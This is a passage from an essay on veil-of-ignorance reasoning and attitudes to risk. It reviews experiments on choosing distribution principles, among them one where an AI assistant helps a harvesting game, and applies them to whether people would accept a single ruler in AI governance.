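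People who rejected the equal split may still have been cautious enough to reject a single ruler. If the ruler has a 70% chance of being good, a chooser with the risk function pᵏ prefers shared control when k is above about 1.32, which means giving a 50% chance a weight below 0.4. Someone who gave it a weight of 0.37 would reject both the equal split and the ruler. Under Buchak's principle, the cautious minority matters more than the majority. If some of the people who chose the equal split did so out of caution, and their caution was reasonable, the default attitude must be at least as cautious as theirs, which would strongly favor shared control over a ruler with a 70% chance of being good.

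The dislike of inequality that Hörisch found isn't a reason to reject a single ruler in the running example, because everyone fares equally well under a good ruler and equally badly under a tyrant. It would matter if a tyrant had favourites, or if people objected to the ruler's own privileges. So experiments about unequal divisions of money may exaggerate how strongly the same people would object to a gamble that everybody wins or loses together.

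### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Gabriel's proposal to choose principles for AI behind a veil led to an experimental test that he co-authored. For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. Some fields had many more trees than others, and participants earned a bonus that grew with their harvest.

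The participant chose whether the assistant would help the players who started out most disadvantaged or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players who already had the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others found out afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, although in most of the studies the researchers told participants that these players were people.

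| Study | What was different | Participants analysed | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants harvested trees in a live game | 707 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 213 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Principles had only the labels A and B | 196 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. For example, if half of those who knew their field chose this principle, about 72% of those behind the veil would. The larger studies give more reliable estimates than the first, whose odds ratio of 9.3 could plausibly be anything from 2.7 to 38.

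A follower of maximin would choose to help the disadvantaged, but that choice doesn't show that people follow maximin. Buchak's chooser or a cautious observer of Harsanyi's kind might do the same. Participants also couldn't choose to maximise the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, the option that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups liked best. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing principles of this kind.

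They conclude that concern for fairness, rather than attitudes to risk, explains the veil's effect. In the first study, participants' answers to a questionnaire about risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2%. This comparison seems to overstate the role of fairness. Participants explained themselves after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged may naturally describe that as fair, whatever the motive. One participant cited not knowing who would get the better field and wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." That could express concern for fairness, a wish to insure against getting the worse field, or both. The questionnaire also measured a general attitude to risk, whereas Hörisch gave people the same gamble with and without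 another person involved.

The study in which participants knew they were playing with programs raises another doubt. The veil made them more likely to help the disadvantaged, even though nobody needs to be fair to a program. Some may have been protecting themselves, or following a habit of fairness without thinking about who would benefit.

The researchers also tested whether people would stand by their choices. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new random field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some participants who had benefited from choosing to help the disadvantaged now had a good field and would gain by switching. In this group, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field when they chose. Most participants who had chosen the largest harvest and then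 moved to a poor field abandoned that principle, and only 29% of those who had chosen it behind the veil kept it.

This is a small-scale version of Rawls's strains of commitment, and the result fits his argument, since people who had bet on the larger total were much less willing to accept a bad position. But the second round was hypothetical, and anyone who lost could simply say they didn't accept their position, which a tyrant's subjects couldn't do.

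The wording also mattered. When the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with letters, they found no significant effect of the veil, though that study was too small to rule one out. Wording would also be a problem in an experiment about political control, because participants would probably respond differently to "a dictator", "a trusted leader" and "Arrangement B".

### When the veil favours the greater good

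Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, seem to have found the opposite. In seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, people who first reasoned behind a veil made more utilitarian choices afterwards. The experiments covered a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues also report that neither anchoring (being influenced by one's first answer), thinking about probabilities nor simply taking other people's perspectives could explain the effect.

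The conflict with the AI experiment disappears once we work out what the veil recommends in cases like these. Suppose one person must die to save five others. Behind the veil, a chooser has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the one dies and a one-in-six chance otherwise. Harsanyi's observer prefers the better chance. So does Buchak's chooser, because with only two outcomes, a higher probability of the good one always raises its weight. Maximin is indifferent, since the worst outcome is death either way. So a choice to save the five doesn't show whether someone averages utilities or gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

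A similar problem arises in a study of scarce ventilators during the pandemic. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked people which policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. The veil moved people towards saving younger patients, and older participants, who had opposed this, came to support it. Suppose a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old need the same ventilator, and each would live to 80 with it but die now without it. The two patients live to 80 and 65 if the younger one gets the ventilator, and to 25 and 80 if the older one does. Saving the younger patient gives both the higher average and the better worst life, so all three rules agree.

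Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings further support consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. The findings may support consequentialism against the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, but they don't support Harsanyi over Buchak, who also judges policies by their results and differs from him only on how to weigh them.

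The change in older participants' views is more useful here because it suggests that imagining the veil can weaken self-interest even among people who know who they are. That would be valuable when the people deciding who controls AI are also those most likely to win control. But an older person answering an online survey gives up very little by changing her mind, unlike the head of a state or company that is leading the AI race.

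### Why one ruler is a different choice

The income and AI experiments involved very little money. A student who drew the low-income class in one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's practice rounds might earn 60 cents instead of $1.30, and the AI experiment offered a harvesting bonus of up to £1.50. Diminishing returns can hardly explain caution about sums too small to affect anyone's life. Participants may have treated the money as a symbol of real incomes, or acted on a general idea of fairness.

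Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the stakes feel larger. In some versions they lowered the worst incomes and raised the best, and in others they gave students a $40 credit and had them choose how to distribute losses from it. Neither change significantly affected the floors that groups set. The like-for-like comparisons involved at most 13 groups each, but larger comparisons across universities showed no significant difference either. Even these raised stakes were far smaller than the risk of permanent tyranny.

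These experiments are weaker evidence against Rawls in particular, because no laboratory can offer an intolerable outcome. That is one of his three conditions for using maximin, so he would have no reason to expect participants to use the rule. Frohlich and Oppenheimer came closer to meeting his condition about unreliable odds, because their groups knew neither how many income distributions there were nor what was in them. But the groups were choosing how to divide income, and Rawls defends his difference principle without maximin. He rules out a single ruler through the priority of equal liberty, which the experiments didn't test, because no participant could lose the right to vote.

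The experiments also tested only uncertainty about one's own place, whereas in the running example the uncertainty is about the ruler. People who accept one kind of gamble may not accept the other. Finally, every arrangement ended with the session, so participants never had to consider whether they could remove someone who treated them badly, or what their grandchildren would think.

### What a better test would need

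An experiment could imitate lasting control. Groups could play a game with many rounds and decide at the start whether to vote on how to divide the money in every round or to let one participant decide for the rest of the game. In another version, the group could dismiss that participant after a few rounds. If people demanded a much higher chance of a good ruler before accepting one they couldn't dismiss, this would show that permanence matters a lot to them.

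The researchers could vary that chance until each person switched. The switching point alone wouldn't identify the rule someone was following, because different rules can imply similar switching points, so the table adds two more questions. One uses the Allais choices from the section on Buchak, first with a decent life almost certain and then with a bad life likely. The other offers the ruler who guarantees everyone 61.

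| Rule | Lowest chance of a good ruler it accepts | Allais choices | Accepts a guaranteed 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 62.5% | Bold in both | Yes |
| Expected utility, logarithmic | 82% | Bold in both | Yes |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | 79% | Cautious, then bold | Yes |
| Maximin on welfare | 100% | Cautious, then indifferent | Yes |
| Rawls's two principles | None | Do not apply | No |

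The logarithmic chooser and Buchak's chooser switch at almost the same point, but they answer the Allais choices differently. Only the guaranteed 61 tests whether someone values having a vote apart from its effect on their welfare.

Experimenters can pay people money but can't assign them levels of welfare, so they would also have to measure how each participant values money and gambles when the outcome affects no one else, as Hörisch did. They could then test Buchak's claim that we should be more cautious with other people's lives than with our own by asking the same participants to choose for a group they don't belong to.

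To study larger stakes, researchers would have to ask people to imagine the futures, because imposing them would be unethical. Answers about imagined tyrannies would be less reliable than choices about real money, but more relevant to how the long-term future should be governed. The sample would also need to be broader than students or, as in the AI experiment, residents of the United Kingdom. Students in Warsaw set income floors nearly twice as high as students in North America did, and people who have lived under a dictatorship may judge the chance of a good ruler differently from people who have not.
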